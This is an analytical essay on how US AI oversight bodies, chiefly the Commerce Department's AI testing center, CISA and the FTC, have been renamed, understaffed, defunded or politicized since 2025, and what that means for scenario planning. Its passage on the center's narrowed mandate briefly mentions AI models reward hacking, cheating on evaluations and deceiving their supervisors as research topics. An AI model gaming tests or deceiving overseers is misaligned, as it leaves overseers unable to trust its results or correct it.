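# Politicization and purging of AI oversight bodies as a variable in AI scenarios

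## How an oversight body can be weakened without changing the law

An AI oversight body is a public organization that tests, investigates or regulates AI systems or the firms that build them. The best-known one in the United States is a small testing center in the Commerce Department. Its staff test frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) for abilities that affect national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological and chemical weapons. Without a vote in Congress, the Trump administration has since January 2025 renamed the center twice, removed one of its leaders after four days and stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Earlier administrations weakened other agencies by similar means. Anyone who writes a scenario about advanced AI has to make an assumption about whether such bodies will still be able to do their jobs.

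A government may find it easier to shrink the office that enforces a rule than to repeal the rule. Suppose a regulation requires AI developers to report serious accidents to an office of forty specialists. To repeal the regulation, an administration must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, give reasons for its decision and defend those reasons in court if somebody sues. It could instead keep the regulation and let the office shrink to five people, who would still receive the accident reports but would not have time to read them.

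*Structural Deregulation*, by the law professors Freeman and Jacobs (2021), traces the difference partly to a gap in the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions. The act's rulemaking requirements do not cover agency management or personnel. Its notice-and-comment step does not cover rules about an agency's own organization, and courts generally treat the president as outside the act. So an administration can transfer specialists, leave posts empty or redraw an office without a comment period and usually with little for a court to review. Some efforts to weaken agencies are so large and open that they do reach a judge, as the spending freezes of early 2025 did.

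### Capacity, authority and independence

The testing center began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), during a presidential campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI" (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). It has been a useful example under all three names because it has much of some things an oversight body needs and almost none of others.

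Capacity is the skill, staff, money and access a body has for doing its work. The center is small but apparently good. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, credited it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, on about $15 million for the year. Capacity is separate from legal authority, which is what a body can by law require of firms or other agencies. The center has almost no legal authority, and a developer that stopped sending in its models would break no statute. *Careers at CAISI*, a page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses the center, describes the leading companies as partners "on a voluntary basis".

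Independence is a body's freedom to reach and publish findings its political superiors dislike. A testing office has it if its staff can report that a model the president has just praised failed a security test without losing their jobs. The center's independence fell in June 2026, when, according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Testing continued, which shows that independence can fall even when capacity does not.

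Political control, the ability of elected leaders to direct what a body does, can coexist with independence. A minister can choose which risks an office studies without interfering with its findings. Much political control is also routine. *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2025) notes that a new president may properly fill nearly 4,000 political posts at the top of the executive branch, pause pending regulations to see whether they fit the new priorities, and propose civil service reforms. In a less routine case, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report in November 2026 that the center, which formally belongs to Commerce, had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement increases political control, but whether it also reduces independence depends on what the White House does with the results.

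Politicization means replacing professional criteria with political ones in choosing staff, setting tasks or releasing findings. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he took over the center. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. If Transformer is right, this was politicization of a single appointment. A purge is the removal of a group of officials because of their loyalties, associations or views. President Trump's dismissals at two agencies early in 2025 seem to have been a small purge. He dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board, two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and several of the agencies' senior lawyers. The board and commission members had time left in their terms, and Freeman and Jacobs note that all those dismissed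 were Democratic appointees.

An oversight body is hollowed out when it loses much of its ability to do its work while its legal mandate stays the same. During Trump's first term, the Agriculture Department relocated two of its offices, and the House Appropriations Committee later called them "shells of their former selves", though their legal duties had not changed. Hollowing out doesn't require a political test for anyone, and an across-the-board budget cut can do it to an agency that no politician has singled out. A government can also politicize an agency while funding it generously.

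### An attack on the agency instead of the rule

Freeman and Jacobs distinguish substantive deregulation, which weakens or rescinds particular rules and policies, from structural deregulation, which undermines an agency's ability to carry out the tasks Congress gave it. Structural deregulation targets the agency's staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation.

Their 2025 article gives an example of each from the first weeks of the second Trump administration. On staffing, the government's personnel office wrote to 2 million civil servants and offered them pay through September if they agreed to resign; about 65,000 reportedly accepted. The dismissals at the labor board and the employment commission were attacks on leadership that left both bodies without a quorum, so neither could do most of its formal business. Freezes on grants and foreign aid put pressure on resources.

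Expertise is listed separately because an agency can lose its knowledge while keeping its headcount. When the Justice Department moved senior lawyers from environmental enforcement to immigration, it still employed as many lawyers, but fewer of those who knew environmental law were working on environmental enforcement. An agency's reputation can also be attacked, as when Trump called the leaders of USAID, the foreign aid agency, "radical lunatics". Such attacks are probably more serious for the AI testing center than for a regulator with subpoenas, which can function even if the industry despises it. The center depends on voluntary agreements, so it needs firms to believe that its testers are competent and discreet. It also needs to recruit people whom those same firms would pay far more.

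Freeman and Jacobs limit the concept to exclude ordinary swings in policy or enforcement from one administration to the next, as well as downsizing as such. They ask whether a change that reduces an agency's ability to function had a legitimate purpose, pursued in good faith, other than weakening the agency. They also say a president of any party could use the technique, and the precedents include Richard Nixon's refusals to spend appropriated money and deliberate understaffing under Ronald Reagan.

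Structural deregulation is defined by its target, and stealth seems to be only a common feature of it, more likely when the body is small and obscure. The 2021 account described the method as stealthy, with many small cuts whose total becomes visible only later, but the 2025 campaign was conducted openly. Elon Musk, then leading the White House's cost-cutting office, boasted online of feeding USAID "into the woodchipper", and Freeman and Jacobs conceded that they had not been pessimistic enough.

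### Sabotage, and how it differs from neglect

A related concept emphasizes motive. In *Administrative Sabotage*, Noll (2022) says that an agency commits sabotage when it deliberately tries to "kill or nullify" all or part of a program that Congress has charged it with administering. A killed program loses its legal force, while a nullified one remains in law but has no practical effect.

Noll's leading case is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to police lenders. In late 2017 Trump made Mick Mulvaney, who had once sponsored a bill to abolish the bureau, its acting director. Mulvaney requested no money for its operations and placed political appointees alongside career division heads whom civil service law protected. Under Mulvaney the bureau rescinded, stayed or delayed major rules and backed a lawsuit in which the challenger asked the Supreme Court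 to strike down the bureau's founding statute.

Sabotage in this sense is easily confused with shirking, drift and capture, which are more familiar. Shirking is doing less than the law requires. Noll imagines Congress ordering the tax authority to audit ten thousand rich taxpayers a year. If the agency doesn't do the audits, it is shirking. If it also fires everyone able to do them, it is committing sabotage as well, because a later director cannot simply resume the audits. Drift means running a program in a way that the enacting Congress would not have chosen but the statute allows, as when a competition agency adopts a narrower idea of anticompetitive conduct. Capture happens when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit. A captured agency may well sabotage its program, but the industry might prefer a strong program that keeps competitors out, so evidence of capture is not enough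 to show sabotage.

The definition is hard to apply because motive is hard to prove. An official can nearly always offer a technocratic reason for moving an office or cutting a team, and judges are reluctant to look for the real one. Outside observers who classify these events have the same difficulty. Freeman and Jacobs's categories are easier to apply because losses of staff and money leave records, while intentions often do not.

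Mulvaney's defense was that "elections do have consequences", and there is a serious theory behind it. Its proponents, including Elena Kagan before she joined the Supreme Court, argue that presidential direction coordinates scattered programs and makes unelected officials accountable to a national electorate. Noll answers that these writers defend presidential control as a means of faithfully executing the laws, not of disabling them. Congress as a whole also represents practically the same voters as the president, and a statute has to get past many more people who could block it. Noll concedes that legislation lags behind opinion, sometimes by decades, but accepts this lag for the sake of stable law. He also concedes that sabotage could be justified in extreme cases, such as a president undermining the Fugitive Slave Act.

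That reply is strong where a statute exists. The concession about lag probably weakens it more in AI than in banking, since a law on frontier models can be out of date before the agency has hired its staff. This somewhat strengthens the case for executive flexibility. But the larger difficulty in applying Noll's argument to AI is that the most important US testing body has no governing statute.

### What the American bodies rest on

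Three kinds of federal body have a part in overseeing AI, and their legal foundations differ a great deal.

| Body | Foundation | Main hold over AI firms | What abolishing it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing center (AISI, CAISI, CAISSI) | Executive action, 2023 | Voluntary agreements | An executive decision |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Act of Congress, 2018 | Mostly advice and shared information | An act of Congress |
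| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Act of Congress, 1914 | Investigations and lawsuits over deceptive, unfair or anticompetitive conduct | An act of Congress |

The testing center's tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are to make voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. These tasks come from the executive branch. In June 2026, FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that the center still lacked formal authorization from Congress. Later that month, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center's existence, tasks and funding into statute. The bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security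 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had already appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026 without having established it in law.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects federal networks and helps private operators defend theirs. An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA joint responsibility for work on the secure deployment of frontier models. The order lists NIST's director among the officials to consult. A statute established CISA, but its role in frontier AI depends on this order, which the next president could withdraw.

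The FTC has the strongest legal basis. Its founding act provides for five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The act allows commissioners to be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a rule known as for-cause protection. Freeman and Jacobs observed that in early 2025 the president apparently regarded such limits as unconstitutional. A president can also halt a commission's formal work, without touching its budget or staff, by removing enough members that it loses its quorum, as happened at the labor board. An agency with a single head does not have this weakness.

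For the FTC and CISA, an opponent can either repeal the statute or drain the agency, and draining is usually easier. The testing center had no statute to repeal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name and purpose in 2025 with an announcement, which NIST (2025) relayed in a set of slides. Under Noll's definition, no one can sabotage the center, because Congress never charged anyone with running it. The case for presidential control is strongest here. One president's appointees set the center up, another's reshaped it, and neither overrode an act of Congress. The five targets of structural deregulation still describe what happened, since an organization needs people, leaders, money, knowledge and a good reputation whether or not a statute created it. Even a legitimate change can harm the testing of frontier models, so its legitimacy and its effects need to be assessed separately.

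### Why scenario writers need two variables

A scenario is a detailed account of how events might unfold over some years, which people use to test plans against a future they cannot predict. A scenario variable is a factor that differs between scenarios and changes their outcomes, such as the year in which AI systems can do most AI research. Who serves as commerce secretary usually isn't a scenario variable, but whether the secretary reads the test results might be.

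Political trajectory is the change, over the period of a scenario, in how much courts, legislatures and elections constrain a country's leader. Oversight capacity is how well the country's public bodies can find out what AI systems do. The two do not always go together. Britain and the United States both hold competitive elections, yet in mid-2026 the British AI Security Institute had, by Transformer's figures, almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is one pair of countries and a rough measure of output, but it shows that democracy does not guarantee capacity. Conversely, Singapore's financial regulator is well regarded, although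 one party has governed the country since 1959.

Some strongmen may also want good testers, because even a leader who faces few constraints gains from knowing which models can break into a rival's networks. Such a leader might fund a testing center well, hire excellent people and keep every result secret. The center's capacity would rise while its independence vanished, and a scenario with a single variable for "quality of oversight" could not represent both changes.

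An oversight body can have the capacity to test models and still have little influence over decisions. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government restricted it in 2026, yet Transformer found little sign that the evaluations affected the decision. A scenario in which government testers discover a dangerous capability has to specify who is told and whether that person can act.

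Still, separate variables can move together. Noll cites a cross-national study by the public administration scholars Michael Bauer and Stefan Becker, who count sabotage among four strategies that populists in office use to transform the bureaucracy. If that pattern holds for AI, a country that is removing limits on its executive is more likely than others to lose independent testers too. A scenario should then couple the two variables, making the value of one depend on the value of the other. The strength of that dependence has to be established from evidence, and it may differ between a center that exists by executive decision and a commission with a century-old statute.

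## Cutting staff and money

An administration can shrink an oversight body with several tools, each of which affects a different group of employees. The Trump administration used most of them across the government starting in January 2025, so there are now good figures on their effects.

### Dismissals, buyouts, freezes and budgets

The quickest way to cut staff is to dismiss people who are still on probation. New federal employees are generally on probation for one or two years, and under the rules of early 2025 they had very limited rights of appeal, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Two district courts ordered about 20 agencies to take probationers back, but higher courts put both orders on hold. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, reported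 that a court eventually ruled the firings illegal but did not require reinstatement for many of the people affected.

Buyouts can remove staff who are harder to dismiss. The deferred resignation program, offered in January 2025, put employees who accepted on paid leave until their departure date. GAO found that agencies had approved 143,904 people for the program by the end of June. A buyout open to nearly everyone probably appeals most to people who already have a good offer elsewhere, and these may be the people a technical office most needs to keep.

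Buyouts also make official headcounts overstate an agency's capacity until the departing staff formally leave. Only 593 of the people in the program had formally left by the end of June 2025, while the others did no work but still counted as employees. Zhang noted in an update that NASA's recorded loss of staff jumped from 12% to 24% when the government added one month of data.

A hiring freeze stops an agency from replacing staff who leave. The January 2025 freeze exempted jobs in immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and the administration later extended it indefinitely. In the first half of 2025, the Commerce Department, which contains NIST and the AI testing center, lost 15.4% of its workforce and hired the equivalent of 2.1%, counting temporary staff.

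Formal layoffs, which the government calls reductions in force, were rare at first. They accounted for 358 of the 134,122 departures that GAO counted across 23 agencies in those six months, and dismissals during probation accounted for about 4,500. Roughly 77% of those who left had retired or resigned. Some of them surely felt pressured to leave, but the records do not show how many.

Budget cuts take effect more slowly than staff cuts. A flat budget becomes a cut as costs rise. If salaries and computing cost 3% more each year, the same sum buys about 6% less in the third year than in the first. A proposed cut may never happen, because Congress decides the budget. For fiscal 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million, a decrease of about $628 million, but Congress enacted $1,847 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that about $663 million of this was for projects picked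 by members of Congress, and that the remaining $1,184 million was still slightly more than the year before. A proposed cut is therefore weak evidence that an agency will have less money. The agency may still lose staff, though, because employees hear about the proposal months before Congress votes and some will start looking for other jobs.

### Why a new technical unit is the most exposed

A new administration can dismiss probationary employees with little trouble, and such dismissals fall hardest on new offices and recently hired teams. AISI was about fifteen months old in February 2025, and most of its staff were still on probation, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). Much the same was probably true of other federal AI specialists. President Biden's hiring drive had brought in 250 of them by October 2024,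 Lawfare (2025) reported, and the officials running it planned to add more than 500 by September 2025.

Pay is the other weakness. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised for an AI research scientist at the center, by then called CAISI. The job paid $120,579 to $195,200 a year and was open only to US citizens. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in summer 2026 that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in industry. An evaluator of frontier models who fears a cut can leave within weeks, possibly for one of the firms that the government tests, whereas a tax auditor or a meat inspector may stay because few private employers want exactly those skills.

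Losing three people would have little effect on a large regulator, but three people are a tenth of a unit of 30, and one of them may be the only person who knows how to run a certain kind of biological test. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

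### What happened at NIST in 2025

By mid-February 2025 NIST had no permanent director, and AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure. On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the program that subsidizes domestic chipmaking under the CHIPS and Science Act. Axios expected the cuts to gut AISI. On the same day Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar number, but reported that officials had not settled how many people to cut, although some employees had received verbal notice.

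Outside groups responded as if AISI were finished. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the cuts would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security.

NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on March 3, about 15% of the number in the February report. Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025) put 42 of them in the CHIPS offices and said "No technical staff were included." Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals but said the 42 were hired under powers in the CHIPS Act, which Congress passed partly to let NIST recruit technical specialists. The line between technical and other staff may therefore have been less clear than Axios suggested. Neither outlet reported any dismissals at AISI that day.

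The feared mass firing did not take place, but NIST still shrank. More than 700 people left during 2025, and the staff fell by 17%, according to Zhang's analysis of government personnel data. Only about 80 took the buyout, and none left through a formal layoff. Even after subtracting the buyouts and the 73 dismissals, more than 500 people left in other ways, presumably by resigning, retiring or reaching the end of a fixed appointment. Some would have left in any year, but the agency would normally have replaced many of them. At the science agencies Zhang examined, new hires in 2025 made up no more than 2% of the workforce.

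By the end of 2025, NIST had lost more staff than was rumored in February, but had dismissed far fewer people than rumored. Observers who watch only for mass firings would have recorded that NIST narrowly avoided major staff losses in March 2025.

The Information Technology Laboratory, which works on computer security and standards, lost about 89 people, roughly 24% of its staff, and had 289 left in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Those who left NIST in 2025 included Matthew Scholl, the chief of its Computer Security Division, two of his group leaders and about ten colleagues, Cybersecurity Dive reported. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, said that the AI testing center "has experienced departures" but gave no number.

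### CISA's larger loss

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was backed by statute but still lost a larger share of its staff than NIST did. In May 2025 it had about 3,732 funded positions, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). By the middle of that year nearly 1,000 people had left or stopped active service, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) asking GAO to look into the cuts. That is about 27% of the funded positions. The loss is the "one-third" cited in most accounts if measured against the people CISA actually employed, since some funded positions were presumably vacant.

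*Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) said that those who left were primarily senior career officials, and *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) said that the administration had forced out nearly all of them. Warner is a Democrat and the Brennan Center often criticizes the administration, so "forced out" is their reading of departures that included many buyouts.

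By November 2026, CISA had gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed director, according to *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026). The nominee, Michael LoSapio, had a hearing that month, but a Democratic and a Republican senator planned to hold up his nomination, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

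Political hostility seems to have mattered more at CISA than at NIST. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with the president's thinking, who said Trump associates the agency with Chris Krebs, the director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The White House budget office instead said, in a summary that MeriTalk quoted, that CISA had put censorship ahead of protecting critical systems and that a smaller budget "refocuses CISA on its core mission". A separate argument for cuts is that some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even when it was fully staffed. LoSapio made a milder version of this argument at the hearing, saying "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security."

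For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed cutting CISA by a further $707 million and as many as 766 jobs, about a quarter of its staff. These proposed cuts should be counted separately from the losses of 2025. Their size is uncertain, since CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) found that another budget document pointed to a different figure. Meanwhile, CISA's acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people.

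In June 2026, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, mentioned a target of about 2,800 staff, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* (2026). The article presented the target as a further reduction, but it also put the current workforce at about 2,200, which would make the target an increase. The administration may have concluded that it had cut too far. Still, 300 recruits would replace less than a third of the people who had left, and few recruits have a senior official's experience.

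*Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026) reported Senator Elissa Slotkin's figures of 1,000 people and $385 million cut in the past year. Her staff figure matches the others. The $385 million should not be added to the $707 million, which Congress would still have to approve.

### The testing center's money and headcount

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. The budget was already that low under President Biden. Congress's instructions for 2026 required "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST but allowed "up to" $10 million for the center, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* shows. An administration could therefore spend less on the center without departing from the instructions.

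Published comparisons with Britain differ mostly in what they count as American money. The Associated Press gave the center's budget in November 2026 as $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer in July gave the center's budget as about $15 million and said the British had almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million. Transformer's figure included the $10 million appropriation plus $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The two accounts therefore roughly agree about Britain, but combining Transformer's ratio with the Associated Press's dollar figure would wrongly put the British budget at only $60 million.

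If Transformer's staff ratio of more than three to one is also right, the British institute has up to twice as much money per person, and the extra money could pay for computing time or outside research.

The center's headcount is less certain. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions (equivalent to 82 full-time workers) and $56 million for all of NIST's AI work in 2026, but its summary table does not list the center separately. Unverified estimates online range from 20 to 30 people. These can be roughly checked against the budget, in which NIST's AI work costs about $680,000 per full-time worker, including equipment and outside contracts. At that rate, the $11 million that NIST gives as the center's current funding would support about 16 people, and $15 million would support about 22. The estimates are therefore plausible, but the center may spend its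 money quite differently from the rest of NIST's AI program.

In its latest request, for fiscal 2027, the administration proposed raising the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's total from $1,847 million to $854 million, according to slides by Gates and Szakal. The increase would add 34 positions to NIST's AI work. Most or all of them would presumably be at the center, because its $17 million increase equals the increase for the whole AI program.

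This is evidence against the idea that the White House set out to underfund the center. Some officials may want it to be both strong and close to the president. But the increase is no more certain than the cuts. House appropriators proposed $725 million for NIST's laboratory programs, slightly less than the administration had requested. The sponsor of a bill on the center thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year.

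### How long a small team takes to recover

A simple equation shows why a short burst of departures can matter for years:

**next year's skilled staff = this year's skilled staff × (1 − departure rate) + hires × share fully trained**

The last term is there because some recruits take time to become useful and some never do. An evaluator may need months to get a security clearance and learn the office's methods.

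A hypothetical unit has 30 skilled people. In a normal year, 10% of them, or three people, leave. The unit hires four people and three-quarters of them become fully trained, so it stays at 30. Then the departure rate rises to 35% for two years before returning to 10%. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism and do not describe the testing center. CISA lost close to 35% in its first bad year, though it has not had two such years in a row.

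If hiring continues as normal, the unit has 22.5 people after the first bad year (30 × 0.65 + 3) and about 17.6 after the second (22.5 × 0.65 + 3). With a hiring freeze in both years, it falls to 19.5 and then to 12.7.

| Illustrative unit | Normal hiring throughout | Hiring freeze in the two bad years |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 |
| After two bad years | 17.6 | 12.7 |
| Five years later, at normal hiring | 22.7 | 19.8 |
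| Ten years later, at normal hiring | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| Years to get back to 27 at normal hiring | 14 | 17 |
| Years to get back to 30 if hiring doubles | 4 | 5 |

At normal hiring, the unit never quite returns to 30 people. Normal hiring was only enough to replace normal losses, so each year closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Doubling the intake shortens the recovery to four or five years, but it requires money and willing applicants, who may be scarce after two years of bad news. If the scare also leaves the departure rate at 15% instead of 10%, normal hiring can support only 20 people (three recruits a year divided by 0.15).

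Recovery is slow in this example partly because normal turnover is low. Kratsios told the House hearing that the center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". A unit of 30 people on three-year tours would lose a third of its staff every year and have to train ten replacements. A two-year hiring freeze would cut it to about 13, nearly as low as in the worse case in the table. But because it normally hires so many people each year, it would be back to 27 within five years of resuming hiring, provided that ten qualified people a year still wanted to come.

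The equation treats all skilled staff as equal, so it is too optimistic where the most senior people leave first. Senior staff also train the recruits, so the share of each intake that gets trained may fall just when the unit needs it to rise.

### Whether AI tools can make up for lost staff

A smaller team with good AI tools may be able to do what a larger one did a few years ago. If so, headcounts overstate the damage from staff cuts. This is somewhat plausible, particularly for testing offices, because much of their work is writing code, repeating tests and reading long documents, and software can now do a good deal of that.

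Before federal agencies buy a product that encrypts data, NIST checks the results of laboratory tests on it. Junior staff used to do this by reading hundreds of pages of technical documents. Automation has helped the agency cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and NIST wants it to bring the review of a product down to days. David Hawes, who manages the program, told an advisory board that this progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be much shorter if those people had stayed, according to CyberScoop.

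Other parts of the work depend on particular people. The government grants security clearances to individuals after investigating them. An agency can run an AI model on a classified network, but someone with a clearance still has to decide what to ask it and who should hear the answer. Access to an unreleased model depends on an agreement with its developer. The center is assigned to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government, in NIST's words, so it needs staff who can negotiate these agreements and whom firms trust with their secrets. CISA did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with at CISA.

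Independence is also a problem, because the best tools come from the companies being tested. An evaluator who relies on a developer's model to examine that developer's next model needs a way to check the tool, and that takes skilled staff too. Developers can use the same tools to build and release systems faster, which gives evaluators more to examine.

How much tools can help depends on how the staff spend their time. Suppose, again for illustration, that they spend half of it on work that software can take over and half on negotiations, classified briefings and judgment. Even if software made the first half instant, each person could do at most twice as much. That would more than make up for the fall from 30 people to 17.6, but after the fall to 12.7 under a hiring freeze, the unit could still only do the work of about 25 people.

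## Changing the name and the task

A government can change what an office does without cutting its staff or budget, by rewriting its assignment. The usual steps are to revoke the order behind the old tasks, write a new mission statement, add tasks that use up staff time, make outside partners accept new terms, and change the name. These steps don't have to happen in that sequence. In the American case, the terms for partners changed about three months before the name did, so anyone watching only the name would have noticed late.

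### From AISI to CAISI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Later that week, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced that Commerce would set up AISI within NIST to support the department's duties under the order. News reports often say that the order itself created the institute, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* did in May 2026. The difference mattered when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. AISI lost much of its purpose but continued to exist, because Commerce had set it up and had not yet decided what to do with it.

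The order had also directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. Revoking it removed the closest thing the federal government had to mandatory disclosure by AI developers.

AISI worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other groups, whose members sign a research agreement with NIST. In March 2025, Wired reported in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* (reprinted by the EMEA Tribune) that NIST had sent members a new version of the agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, along with the development of tools to label synthetic content and trace its origin. It now asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness."

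That phrase could cover a fair test of whether a model favors one party, or pressure on developers to make models agree with the government. Whichever NIST meant, changing the terms can redirect research without forbidding any. For example, a university group that works on labeling fake images has less reason to join a consortium that no longer mentions the subject.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on June 3, 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." This is an odd description of AISI, which had no power to limit anyone. The same statement made national security the main reason for the center's testing.

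A statement in a press release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The mandates only partly support this reading.

### What the new mandate dropped, kept and added

AISI's tasks appear in the 2023 announcement and in the U.S. Department of Commerce's May 2024 summary of AISI's strategy, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. CAISI's tasks appear in Lutnick's statement.

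| Subject | AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Potential and emerging risks | National security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones | Kept, narrowed |
| Guidelines and standards | Safety, security and testing | Security, plus help with industry's voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention | Dropped |
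| Harms already occurring | Help researchers "address known impacts" | No mention | Dropped |
| Outside partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Industry's main contact in government | Narrowed |
| Other countries | Align work with allied safety institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards | Largely replaced |
| Rivals' AI systems | No separate task | Test for backdoors, foreign influence and other weaknesses | Added |
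| International competition | No separate task | Assess who is ahead and who uses whose AI | Added |

The work closest to national security survived best. CAISI was to keep making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for capabilities in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. AISI had tested models for the same dangers in 2024.

The word "demonstrable" could narrow the testing considerably. Staff can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code by having it attack a test machine. It is harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model would deceive the people supervising it, and an official who disliked that research could use the word to stop it. There is little sign that anyone has. The center's careers page on the NIST website still lists "reward hacking" among the risks its security team studies. Reward hacking, a standard topic in AI safety research, is when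 a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The center has also published a blog post on models that cheat on evaluations. Staff seem to have kept some of the earlier safety work under the heading of security.

The change in foreign policy was sharper. Under Biden, Commerce launched an international network of safety institutes so that AISI and its counterparts abroad could coordinate their science. Under Lutnick, the center was to represent American interests against foreign regulators. The network still exists, but its name no longer includes "safety". According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, CAISI founded it in November 2024, seven months before CAISI existed, so NIST has applied the name CAISI to AISI's past as well.

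### Seventeen new tasks

New tasks can weaken an agency's work on its old ones, even without replacing them, because the same people have to do both. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center seventeen tasks. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, groups them under security research, national security evaluations, analysis of global competition, measurement science, coordination among agencies and voluntary standards. If the unverified estimates of 20 to 30 staff are right, the center had fewer than two people per task.

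Some of the seventeen are close to what AISI did. According to *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), one is for NIST, including the center, to help add AI failures to existing government and industry plans for responding to cyber incidents. Others had different purposes. The plan directed the center to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, and the recruitment page listed "measuring foreign political bias in models" as a project. The request to reduce ideological bias, which first appeared in the partners' agreement, had become at least partly a study of other countries' models.

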